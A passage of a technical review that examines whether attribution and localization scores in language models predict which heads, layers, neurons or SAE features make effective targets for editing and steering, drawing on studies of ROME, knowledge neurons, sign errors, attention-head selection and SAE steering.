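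This is better evidence for control than for faithfulness. The benchmark averages the ratio of the two logit gaps over different numbers of parts, so sets that exactly reproduced the model's behavior would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the selected parts favored the right answer several times as strongly as the whole model does. The method trains for a large logit gap, which rewards leaving out parts that oppose the answer even though the model normally uses them. Omitting those parts helps strengthen the answer but gives an incomplete account of the original computation.

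The learned ranking's advantage over integrated gradients mostly disappears under a different measure, which gives more weight to small sets and depends only on whether the right answer stays ahead. On that measure, it was better for some kinds of parts and slightly worse for others. Changing how often training drew small values of $k$ put it ahead again but somewhat worsened the benchmark score.

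A learned selector can also keep parts that matter only in combination. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) studied the names task in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. When they kept only a small part of the model, attribution patching dropped heads that work together to stop the model from copying the repeated name. They preserved those heads by using attribution patching only to narrow the candidates and a learned pruning step to choose among them. This combined method was also 46% faster than the baseline algorithms, with no loss of faithfulness.

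Arora and colleagues also compared learned scores with gradient scores for selecting weights. In models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, they tried to undo one behavior that fine-tuning had added. To do this, they returned a small share of the weights to their earlier values. The gradient scores came from a variant of integrated gradients with the same training objective. Resetting the weights selected by either ranking changed the behavior substantially, and the learned ranking led to a larger change.

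The two rankings differed more clearly in their side effects. Restoring 1% of the larger model's weights lowered its instruction-following score from 74.7% to 47.5% with the gradient ranking, but only to 71.7% with the learned one. Restoring 2% of the smaller model's weights lowered its math accuracy from 29.5% to 10.5% with the gradient ranking and to 28.5% with the learned one. The gradient scores were thus accurate enough to find weights that controlled the behavior, but not to avoid weights that other abilities depended on.

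## Evidence from correlation: do interventions work better where scores are higher?

Deletion experiments change many parts of a model together, so they measure the quality of a selector's whole list. In correlation studies, researchers score many places in a model, intervene at each one separately, and check whether the intervention works better where the score is higher. This tests whether scores predict success, which a single successful edit cannot show.

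A score can be a good selector even when its correlation with the true effects is low. Suppose that 10 of a model's 1,000 parts have large effects and the other 990 have tiny ones. A score that ranks those 10 first and orders the rest at random selects the right 10 parts, but its rank correlation with the true effects is only about 0.03. The correlation can also be near zero because almost every intervention succeeds, which leaves little variation to predict, or because the score measures a different effect from the one the researcher wants.

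### Causal tracing and edits to facts

The best-known study of this kind is *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, in which Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether facts are easier to edit in the layers where causal tracing locates them. They used 652 facts that GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) completes correctly. For each fact, they added noise to the subject, restored the original activations of five adjacent MLP layers at a time, and measured what share of the correct answer's lost probability returned.

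They then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers. In each edit, ROME searched for an MLP output that makes the model give a new, false answer, and changed one weight matrix to produce it. The rewrite score measures success as a share of the largest possible gain in probability:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{new answer}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}.$$

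At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits tended to work slightly worse on facts with stronger tracing effects at that layer. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

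These percentages partly reflect a ceiling effect. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so failures in the last layer probably account for most of the 94.7%. Edits there fail because ROME mainly changes the MLP's output at the subject's last token, and no later attention heads can carry that change to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. Almost every edit in the other layers succeeded, so there was little variation in success left to predict, even with a perfect map of where GPT-J stores each fact.

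A ceiling can't be the whole explanation for the missing link, because the tracing effect also added little in results that a ceiling would affect less. For MEMIT, a relative of ROME that spreads the edit over several layers, the choice of layer explained only 67.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 67.8%. ROME's success on paraphrased prompts also varied more. The layer explained 27.9% of that variance, and adding the tracing effect raised it to 30.3%. The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL, on a second set of facts, and when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them.

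Another possibility is that most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of them. To check this, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts with the most concentrated tracing effects. The tracing effect still added only 0.2 percentage points.

### Making the edit more like the score

Causal tracing measures how well a state restores a true answer when noise is added to the subject, whereas ROME inserts a false answer with the subject left clear. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing tasks, some closer to what tracing measures, using ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. The table uses their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The last column gives the largest increase in explained variance from tracing across the four editing methods.

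| Task | Aim of the edit | Largest addition from tracing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more likely when the subject is noisy | 3.2 |

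The link partly returned for fact forcing, which has the same input, target and aim as tracing. Adding tracing results to layer choice as a predictor raised the explained variance from 69.7% to 72.4% when one layer was fine-tuned, and from 63.4% to 66.6% when five were. Both increases are about 9% of the variance that layer choice left unexplained. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

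Hase and colleagues attribute the difference to the noisy input, since changing the target or the direction of the edit had little effect. The noise cannot be enough on its own, however, because tracing added only 0.3 points for ROME on the same task. The erasure result matters more in practice. Someone who wants to remove a fact would expect knowing its location to help, but tracing added almost nothing for erasure. Lowering the probability of an answer is a weak test of unlearning, though.

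Hase and colleagues explain the main result by proposing that an edit to one layer can override information that builds up in others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is plausible because ROME searches for any output vector that produces the new answer after passing through the later layers, whether or not the chosen layer held the old answer. Optimized edits to random attention heads can succeed for a similar reason. But Hase and colleagues also point out a difficulty with their explanation: swapping a transformer's layers severely damages it, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream.

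Tracing was more useful for coarser choices. It identified the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same in models that start with a blank answer and fill it in over several steps. Causal tracing and a score based on activation times gradient both identified early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token, and edits worked best at that token and in roughly those layers. The best layers for editing didn't exactly match the ones tracing identified, so Park and Jo chose the layers by testing edits directly.

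The comparison between models also shows that a stronger tracing effect need not mean easier editing. At similar levels of confidence in the answer, the peak tracing effect in LLaDA, a diffusion model, was only 18% to 57% as high as in LLaMA-3-8B, an ordinary language model of the same size. One-token answers were nevertheless about as easy to edit in both kinds of model. Longer answers were much harder to edit in the diffusion models because of how the edit was optimized, not where it was made. The edit had been optimized only for an answer made entirely of blanks, and it often failed once the model had filled in some of them. Including partly filled answers in the optimization restored much of the performance.

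### The dispute over knowledge neurons

A similar argument concerns single neurons. Earlier work described an MLP as a memory whose neurons respond to shallow patterns in the text, such as periods of time that end in the letter "a". In 2022, Dai, Dong and colleagues proposed that some of these "knowledge neurons" store facts, for instance that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. They tested this by raising or lowering the activations of the neurons they had found for a fact, which made the model express that fact more or less strongly.

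*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) questions the inference from patterns to knowledge. The check by Dai and colleagues supports the control claim more strongly than the localization claim. A neuron that raises the probability of "Ottawa" whenever a text mentions Canada and capitals would pass this check even if the model computed the answer elsewhere.

A correlation study would test the theory more strictly by amplifying many neurons, including low-scoring ones, and checking whether the high-scoring ones changed the fact more. The check by Dai and colleagues, as Hase and colleagues describe it, covered only the neurons that the method had picked.

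### Sign errors in five models

A score can also fail to predict which models are controllable. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) studied mathematical solutions that five models got wrong because of a single plus or minus sign. The two tasks were computing determinants of 4×4 matrices and integrating by parts. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B gave a determinant as 323 instead of 83 because it wrote a minus where a plus belonged and then did the remaining arithmetic correctly.

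To find where a model chose the sign, they decoded the residual stream after each layer as if it were the final one, and measured the written sign's lead, meaning how far its logit exceeded the other sign's. In 70% to 100% of errors, depending on the model and task, this lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers. They then subtracted a direction associated with minus signs at a few late layers that contributed most to the lead. At the strongest of three standard doses, this flipped between 4% and 93% of the wrongly written minus signs in new test cases, though the 93% comes from only 14 errors.

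The next table combines the test cases with an earlier batch that the researchers used to choose the layers and the direction. A random direction of the same size flipped 1 of 923 signs.

| Model | Determinant errors with a late peak | Minus signs flipped, determinants | Minus signs flipped, integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 39% | 54% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 28% | 37% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 81% |
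| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 76% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 3% | 4% |

On determinants, the rank correlation between the first two columns of figures is −0.7, but with five models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this far from zero 23% of the time. Four of the models flipped at similar rates, so the gap between localization and control comes mainly from Phi-4. The share of late peaks also varies too little to predict much. Correct answers also peaked late in most models, as did the signs in plain subtraction problems.

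Agarwal and colleagues found two differences that help explain the result for Phi-4. First, its wrong signs had much larger leads, with a median of 17.8 logits on determinants, compared with roughly 0.5 to 7.5 in the other models. Second, about 15 late layers contributed to the lead, and the two layers that the researchers steered supplied only 19% of the positive MLP contributions on determinants and 26% on integration. Removing the usual contributions of all 15 layers lowered the lead by just 1.34 logits on average, so most of it must have come from elsewhere or been restored through compensation.

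The large leads cannot be the whole explanation, because steering cut Phi-4's lead roughly in proportion to its size. On determinants, it shrank the lead to about 0.58 times the original, which leaves the same sign ahead whether the lead was 3 logits or 30. The proportion doesn't hold exactly, since the only two cases that flipped on the earlier batch had the smallest leads. The direction does affect the sign in Phi-4, but a standard dose is too weak. When the researchers set the dose separately for each case, using its measured response, they flipped 5 of 10 determinant errors and 2 of 6 integration errors.

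The study's title holds only for a narrow meaning of localization. A late peak shows when the sign becomes readable in the residual stream, but many layers could have contributed to producing it. If localization meant that a few layers supplied most of the contribution, Phi-4 would probably count as poorly localized, and its failure to respond would be less surprising. Within a model, the layer scores did distinguish useful layers to intervene on from useless ones. In Llama, subtracting the direction at the two chosen layers reduced the lead, while subtracting it at two layers in the middle of the network had almost no effect.

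Agarwal and colleagues suggest that how a layer affects the sign predicts an intervention's success better than the layer's depth does. They argue that a fixed push toward a minus, which some layers apply whatever the model is writing, is easier to subtract than the effect of layers that amplify whichever sign is already ahead. Their own data fit this poorly. They describe Llama's key layer as a pure amplifier and Qwen's as the clearest fixed push, yet Llama's signs flipped more often on both tasks. A high flip rate also doesn't mean that the model does better mathematics, since the same intervention on determinants turned 95% of Llama's correctly written minus signs into errors.

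Depth also failed as a predictor in *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), which used people's corrections of AI agents to locate and repair the computations behind failures in five model families. The researchers wrote down in advance a rule that used the depth of the strongest causal effect to predict when guided editing would work, but the rule failed on new families. Location still had some value in Qwen, where training only the located band of layers met their criteria with 3.3 million trainable parameters, compared with 15 million for training every layer.

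### Scores that explain something else

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared attribution scores with the effects of changing SAE features in GPT-2 Small. They trained probes on the features to predict whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to the probes' predictions. They steered each of 116 features and measured the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

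The scores explain the probe, but the effects were measured on the language model, whose later layers may ignore a feature that the probe relies on. Given this mismatch, the scores and effects agree on importance perhaps better than expected. The rank correlation between the size of the score and the size of the effect was 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network. For direction, meaning whether the feature favored "wonderful" or "awful", the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither significantly different from zero.

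Averaging SHAP values probably explains part of the result for direction. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its activation and its average activation in a background sample. Over many similar sentences the positive and negative differences nearly cancel, so the sign of the averaged score is close to arbitrary. The probe's weights don't have this problem, and they predicted the direction of the effect with a correlation of 0.41, but they didn't help predict its size. A selector for steering could take the direction from the weights and the importance from SHAP, although Xie and Al-Moubayed did not test that combination.

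The outcome was also noisy. When the researchers edited sentences so that the correct change in sentiment was known, the preference for "wonderful" moved the right way in only 70% to 77% of cases. This noise lowers every correlation, even for a perfect score. It doesn't affect their finding that agreement between attribution methods is a poor guide to accuracy. For the neural-network probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, far better than any of them agreed with the measured effects.

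Scores that describe an SAE as a whole show a similarly modest link. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of about 0.30 between how interpretable SAEs were and how well they steered a model. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE of a pair also steered better about 65% of the time. These scores measure interpretability rather than attribution, but people often use interpretability to choose features.

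*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) found no useful link between two scores for the parts of a reward model, which rates a language model's responses during training. One score was each part's direct contribution to the rating. The other was the change in the rating after patching in that part's activations from a worse response. The average rank correlation between the scores was −0.26 in one reward model and −0.03 in another, but each average covers only three pairs of responses, with 64 parts scored per pair.

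Direct contributions and patching effects were bound to disagree somewhat, because direct contributions don't count the effects early layers have through later ones. On one pair, the last three MLPs had the largest direct contributions, but patching the first MLP changed the rating by 30.3. The average gap between better and worse responses in that category was only 6.4, so patching the first MLP may have put the model in an unfamiliar state. If it did, neither score would be a good guide to improving the reward model.

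### A small trial push

If mismatch causes many of the weak correlations, a score should predict an intervention's effects better when it is derived from the intervention itself. Jing, Tian and colleagues tested this on 3,000 question-and-answer items in *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026). For each item, they built several steering directions and added them at two layers of Qwen3-1.7B. They measured how much each intervention changed the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one, and whether it disturbed related facts or general knowledge. An intervention counted as effective, or as damaging, if its effect was larger than 95% of the effects from random directions.

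The task was to forecast the results of pushes of size 0.25 and 0.5. The forecasts were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with a given outcome receives a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the average AUROC over eight outcomes, including effectiveness and damage, on held-out items.

| Information available to the predictor | AUROC |
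|---|---|
| The model's initial preferences, the dataset, the steering method and the layer | 0.686 |
| The same, plus static localization | 0.688 |
| The same as in the first row, plus the response to a push of size 0.1 | 0.848 |

Across all the experiments, static localization added 0.002 on average and the trial push added 0.177. The pattern also appeared in two other models and in tests of the predictor on held-out datasets or subjects.

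The study is weaker evidence against attribution than it may seem. Its measures of static localization describe how well the activations for right and wrong answers separate, how salient a direction is, and whether different methods find the same direction. They don't include causal tracing or activation patching. The trial push is also closely related to a gradient score, because dividing the response to a small push by the size of the push estimates the gradient in that direction. The result therefore supports scores that measure the effect of the planned intervention over scores that only describe the activations.

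The best forecasts, however, used more than a single number. The matching response to the small push predicted whether a stronger push would be effective with an AUROC of 0.708. Using all the small-push responses, including those on related facts and general knowledge, raised this to 0.793. Adding all the other information raised it only to 0.815.

Better forecasts were also useful in practice, though less than the AUROC would lead one to expect. On 100 further items, Jing and colleagues used the forecasts to choose the strength of each push or to do nothing. Compared with a fixed strength, this reduced the share of pushes that damaged related facts from 6.0% to 1.8% when lowering the preference for the correct answer, and from 5.2% to 2.2% when raising it. But for raising the preference, the results were not significantly better than leaving the model alone.

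Even the best method's pushes were effective for only 13.1% of items, compared with 9.5% for random directions. The outcomes measured were also only preferences between two fixed answers. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote freely, steering often changed the text but did not correct wrong answers. The forecasts also carried over poorly to ROME edits, so a trial push in the activations is not a reliable test of a change to the weights.

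### Scoring the planned intervention

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared the two kinds of score directly. They used SAE features from four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as recalling capitals and simple arithmetic. Let $H$ be the model's activations on a prompt, $\Delta(H)$ the change that the planned intervention makes to them, and $F$ the log-probability of the answer. Their attribution score is the average over prompts

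$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right].$$

This is attribution patching, but it uses the planned change instead of the difference between two inputs. The alternative was a linear probe that predicts the answer's log-probability from a feature's activation. The probe's slope multiplied by the planned change in the feature predicts the intervention's effect.

The probe can fail when two features always have the same activation but only the second affects the output. Suppose the output rises by 1 for each unit of the second feature's activation. A probe on the first feature will also find a slope of 1, because the two features never differ in ordinary text. But steering the first feature alone changes nothing, so the gradient with respect to it is correctly zero.

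For small steering pushes, the median ratio of the measured effect to the attribution score was between 1.000 and 1.001 in all four models. Calculus guarantees this for a small enough push, so the result mainly confirms that the code worked. The probe's error is more informative. Among features chosen for their large probe slopes, the typical slope was 130 to 400 times the measured effect.

Ablation is a harder test because it makes a larger change. Among ablations that had any effect, gradient predictions made separately for each prompt had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the probe, because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. In three of the models, 29% to 37% of ablations had a non-negligible attribution score but a probe prediction near zero, mostly because the feature was never active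 at the final token, the only one the probe could use. In Llama, however, this was true of only 4% of ablations, and the probe still predicted the right sign in only 35% of cases, compared with 97% for the gradient.

The better scores also led to better choices of which features to steer. When the researchers steered features up to the strength of their largest natural activation, attribution had ranked the most effective feature first in 16 of 28 groups, compared with one for the probe and three for a statistical measure of how much each feature's activation matters for predicting the answer. At five times that strength, the measured effect of most features differed from the attribution score by more than half of the score, and attribution's ranking advantage weakened.

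## Evidence from comparison: steering with different selectors

To test how much a better choice of targets would improve the result, researchers have kept the steering method fixed and changed only the selector, both for attention heads and for SAE features. This test is more direct than correlating scores with effects, which doesn't show the size of the improvement. In most of these comparisons, the best selectors are the ones whose scores measure the effect of a change close to the planned one.

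### Five ways to choose attention heads

Generative Causal Mediation, the method of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, applies activation patching to whole responses instead of single tokens. Suppose the goal is to make a model write in verse. The method runs the model on "Respond in prose. What is truth?" but replaces one head's output with that head's output from a run on "Respond in verse. What is truth?" The head scores highly if this makes the verse response more likely relative to the prose one.

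The researchers compared five selectors on three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters: activation patching; attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching; knockouts, which set a head's output to zero; the probes of Li and colleagues; and random choice. The three tasks were to make a model refuse harmless requests, criticize a haiku that the user claims to love, and write in verse.

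The researchers used each selector to choose heads for three steering methods. Difference-in-means steering adds the average difference between a head's activations on the two kinds of prompt. Mean steering replaces the head's output with its average on the contrasting prompts. ReFT (representation fine-tuning) trains a small adapter for each head on examples of the wanted response and takes the steering vector from it. For every combination, they steered 12 different fractions of the heads, from 1% to 100%, at ten strengths. The table gives the average success rate over these 120 settings and the nine model-task pairs.

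| Selector | Difference in means | Mean steering | ReFT | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 51% | 39% | 31% | 40% |
| Attribution patching | 51% | 38% | 32% | 40% |
| Probes | 37% | 37% | 29% | 34% |
| Random heads | 32% | 27% | 24% | 27% |
| Knockouts | 41% | 16% | 21% | 26% |

Activation patching beat random heads in 24 of the 27 combinations of model, task and steering method. It beat probes in 18 and tied with them in three. Attribution patching came within 6 percentage points of activation patching in 26 of the 27, so errors in the gradient estimate hardly affected the quality of the selection. The close match also suggests that the code did not use the reversed subtraction printed in the paper.

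### The best selector depends on the steering method

Heads selected by knockout did better than random heads in all nine cases with difference-in-means steering, but worse in eight of nine with mean steering. A head gets a high knockout score when removing it favors the new response over the original one. Such a head helps keep the model writing prose, but it may not be able to make the model write verse. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a similar difference in GPT-2 between the heads that matter for removing a signal and those that matter for inserting one.

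This doesn't explain why knockouts did so much worse with mean steering. One possible reason is that mean steering replaces a head's output, while difference-in-means steering adds to it. Replacing the output of heads that the original response relied on may make the text worse, and a response counted as a success only if it was also fluent and relevant.

Probes show the opposite pattern on some tasks. When Qwen had to write verse, difference-in-means steering succeeded 17% of the time with heads chosen by probes, the same as with random heads, and 36% with heads chosen by knockouts. With mean steering, the heads chosen by probes did best at 45%, and those chosen by knockouts fell to 8%. The best ranking of heads for this model and task therefore depended on the steering method.

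Patching probably works well because it measures something close to the planned intervention, but the mean steering result doesn't fit this explanation well. Mean steering is the method most like activation patching, since both overwrite a head's output with values from contrasting prompts. Yet patching led probes by only 2 percentage points with mean steering, compared with 14 with difference-in-means steering. High steering strengths may explain the small lead. Patching inserts a natural value, whereas nine of the ten strengths multiplied the head's whole average output by between 2 and 10, making mean steering much less like patching.

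The choice of heads mattered least for ReFT, which can adapt its vectors to any set of heads. On the verse task with OLMo, random heads reached 43%, compared with 33% for heads chosen by activation patching and 45% for those chosen by attribution patching.

### Tuning, sample size and side effects

Averaging over 120 settings favors a selector that works across many of them, but a user would tune the settings and keep the best ones. After tuning, the choice of selector can become irrelevant. On the haiku task, steering a random 3% of the heads was enough for a 100% success rate.

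Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report p-values far below 0.001, based on 3,240 paired results per comparison. These results come from different settings tested on the same 50 prompts per task, so they are not independent. One setting in 12 also steers every head, so the choice of selector makes no difference there. The nine combinations of model and task are a more realistic sample size. With difference-in-means steering, heads chosen by activation patching beat random heads in all nine, which would happen by chance about once in 500 times if the nine were independent.

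The researchers also used the same 50 pairs of prompts to choose the heads, compute the vectors and test the results. On new prompts, steering the heads chosen by their method reduced flattery 10% to 30% of the time, produced refusals 40% to 80% of the time and produced verse 20% to 80% of the time. They did not use the new prompts to test heads chosen by probes or at random, so patching's lead might be smaller on those prompts.

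Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judged the responses and agreed with one human annotator in 82% to 95% of cases, depending on the question. For refusals, it judged whether the response was more hesitant than the one before steering, so a response that hesitated and then complied could also pass. One steered model declined to write a speech promoting peace because the speech might glorify violence. The task called for such refusals, but a user who wanted a safer model would not want them.

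Steering every head at strength 1 often worked about as well as steering a selected few at higher strength, though it sometimes made responses less fluent or less relevant. But on MMLU, the smallest selected sets tended to reduce accuracy the most, while steering all heads at strength 1 barely reduced it. Steering few heads therefore does not guarantee few side effects, probably because a small set needs stronger steering.

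### Heads that give the user's instruction too much weight

If a system prompt tells a model to answer in English and the user asks for French, the system prompt should take priority, but models often follow the user. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* describes a way to correct this by steering selected attention heads. For each head, the selector computes how much each instruction contributes through that head to the logit of the next token. If the user's instruction contributes more, the method multiplies the head's value vectors for the system instruction by 3.5 and those for the user's instruction by 0.25.

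The score closely matches the intervention. With the attention weights fixed, a token's direct contribution through a head is proportional to its value vector, so multiplying the vector by 3.5 multiplies the contribution by the same factor.

The table shows results for other selectors on Llama-3.1-8B with the same kind of edit, averaged over four versions of the test. A program checked whether each response obeyed the system instruction, so these results don't depend on a judge model.

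| Heads steered | Responses that obey the system instruction | Responses that collapse into repetition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | not reported |
| Selected by direct contribution | 82.0% | 0.02% |
| Selected by gradient times activation | 82.4% | 0.02% |
| All heads | 83.0% | 0.29% |
| A random half | 61.6% | 0.35% |
| Only the heads that direct contribution did not select | 9.8% | 0.38% |

Steering the unselected heads, a check few other studies include, had almost no effect on obedience. This is strong evidence that the selector separated useful heads from useless ones. But steering all the heads worked slightly better than steering only the selected ones. The benefit of selection was a lower rate of collapse, though only about 3 responses in 1,000 collapsed even with all heads steered.

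The random half achieved 72% of the improvement. On average it would contain half of the useful heads, so about half of them seem to be enough for most of the effect. The comparison isn't well matched, though. The researchers don't report how many heads direct contribution selected, or whether the random half was spread similarly across the layers. If direct contribution selected well over half of the heads, some of its advantage came from steering more of them.

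Gradient times activation also estimates a head's effects through later layers, which direct contribution omits, but this made no practical difference. One reason may be that the edit is coarse. Several heads in this model share the same value vectors, and the method steers the whole group if it flags any head in it, so somewhat different rankings can lead to nearly the same edit.

### Input features and output features

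In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods, even simple alternatives outperformed SAE features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) attributes much of this poor performance to the choice of features. People usually pick a feature by looking at the text that activates it, but a feature that responds to a concept does not necessarily make the model write about that concept.

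They define two scores to tell these roles apart. Both use the 20 vocabulary tokens whose stored vectors best match the feature's direction. These are the tokens the feature would promote if it acted directly on the logits. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20.

For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and find the token on the list that the model now ranks highest. Let $p$ be that token's probability, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The score is the change in a weighted probability:

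$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p.$$

The weight makes little difference because Gemma-2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens. Even a rank of 1,000 lowers $P$ by only 0.4%, so the score is close to a plain change in probability.

One feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately had no useful effect on the text, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its 20 tokens are forms of the word "hair". Amplifying it made the model write about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

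Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. High input scores were typical in the first half of the layers, and high output scores were typical in the last third. Features in between usually scored low on both. Few features scored high on both, and those that did often promoted words that commonly follow the ones they detect. For example, steering with a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

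To test the output score as a selector, they steered with each feature and counted how often its 20 tokens appeared in the continuations. The tokens appeared an average of 0.5 to 0.6 times per continuation for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 times for features with output scores of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random had no significant effect. Roughly a third of the improvement came from the choice of layers, since using all features from the later layers raised the average to about 0.8.

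This test favors the output score because the score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens. The score is in effect a short trial of the intervention, much like the small pushes Jing and colleagues used for their forecasts. A feature that changed the tone of a text without promoting particular words would score low but might still be useful.

### The size of the gain from filtering

AxBench provides a more independent test. A language model rates each steered response from 0 to 2 on concept inclusion, instruction following and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Arad and colleagues tested 1,000 concept-feature pairs from two layers of Gemma-2-9B. They report a two- to threefold improvement after removing features with low output scores.

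That figure compares Arad and colleagues' filtered results with the unfiltered scores AxBench reported, 0.191 and 0.140. When Arad and colleagues repeated the unfiltered test, they got 0.293 and 0.387. Filtering raised these scores to 0.546 and 0.470, or 1.9 and 1.2 times as high. Different instructions in the two studies, or an unstable judge, may explain the rest of the reported gain.

The filter drops every concept whose feature has a low output score, rather than finding a better feature for it, and the reported score is an average over the concepts that remain. The other methods in the benchmark were scored on all the concepts, so the comparison favors the filtered features. Even so, asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07, roughly twice as high as the filtered features.

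*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* supports the basic finding with 90 SAEs on three models. Selecting features by output score raised the steering score by 71% to 80%. The study also proposes a selector that does not need a list of tokens. It amplifies a feature and measures how much the top of the next-token distribution changes. With $p_j$ as the probabilities of the $k$ most likely tokens, the measure is

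$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_j,$$

and the score is the absolute change in $C_k$. The researchers treat a lower value as greater confidence, but the reverse can hold. With $k = 2$, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69. The mistake doesn't affect the selection, because the ranking ignores the sign of the change.

| Model | No selection | Output score | Change in token confidence |
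|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The reported 52.5% advantage over the output score seems to be the difference between the two selectors' percentage gains over no selection. Compared directly with the output score, the new selector's results are 41%, 37% and 13% higher. The researchers also divided the ranked features into tiers, steered with each tier and kept the best one for each SAE. Some of the advantage may come from this extra search, since the steering results influenced the selection.

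Even so, a score that ignores which tokens change can compete with one that checks for particular tokens. Many SAE features seem to have little effect on the output when amplified, and most of the benefit may come from excluding them.

The study also concludes that interpretability no longer helps steering among the most effective features. However, the researchers correlated each SAE's interpretability with its percentage gain from selection, not with its steering score after selection. SAEs that steer well before selection have less room for a large percentage gain, and the more interpretable SAEs tended to start with higher scores. The lack of a correlation (Kendall's tau of −0.07) therefore doesn't support the conclusion.

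### Predicting steerability from the SAE's weights

The output score and the change in token confidence each require running the model with the feature amplified. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, asked whether the directions of the features alone can predict which ones are easy to steer. For each feature $f$, they looked for the smallest strength that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points:

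$$\alpha^*(f) = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha, f) - B(0) \ge 0.10\},$$

where $B$ is the share of 100 prompts that the model refuses. Their main predictor is a feature's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbors in the SAE.

Features in crowded regions needed less steering strength. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the rank correlation between crowding and $\alpha^*$ was −0.546 across 73 features. This is probably because a push along one direction also moves the activation along every similar direction. If a neighbor has a cosine similarity of 0.5, a push of 4 along the chosen feature moves the activation by 2 along the neighbor. This helps only if the neighbors also promote refusal. The neighbors of easily steered features pointed much more towards refusal than the neighbors of other features.

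The correlations were weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, between −0.16 and −0.27 across two layers and two measures of crowding. In Qwen3-8B, the correlation vanished among features that reached the threshold. When Khan and colleagues included the features that never reached it, the correlation became positive, at about 0.28. They take this to mean that geometry predicts whether a feature is steerable at all. But crowded features were harder to steer in Qwen3-8B, the opposite of what they found in Gemma.

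The predictor also doesn't replace testing a feature's effect. Khan and colleagues measured geometry only for features that were more active on harmful prompts and that measurably changed the model's output when amplified. The differences among these features were modest. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 87 of the 88 features that reached the threshold did so at a strength of 2, 3 or 5.

In an SAE with 65,000 features, crowding, a geometric measure, predicted $\alpha^*$ better than one kind of trial push. Its correlation with $\alpha^*$ was −0.435, compared with −0.339 for the change in refusal rate at a strength of 1. Refusal rate is a coarse measure because a push can make refusal more likely on every prompt without changing any responses. The keyword check for refusals also missed 42.5% of the refusals that a second judge found in a sample of 160 responses. A change in logits might have predicted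 $\alpha^*$ better than either crowding or the change in refusal rate.

### Replacing features within the top group

Many steering methods combine a hundred or more features into one vector, so it is unclear how precisely the features need to be ranked. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) tests four selectors that rank features by how differently they activate on desired and undesired text, not by their effect on the output.

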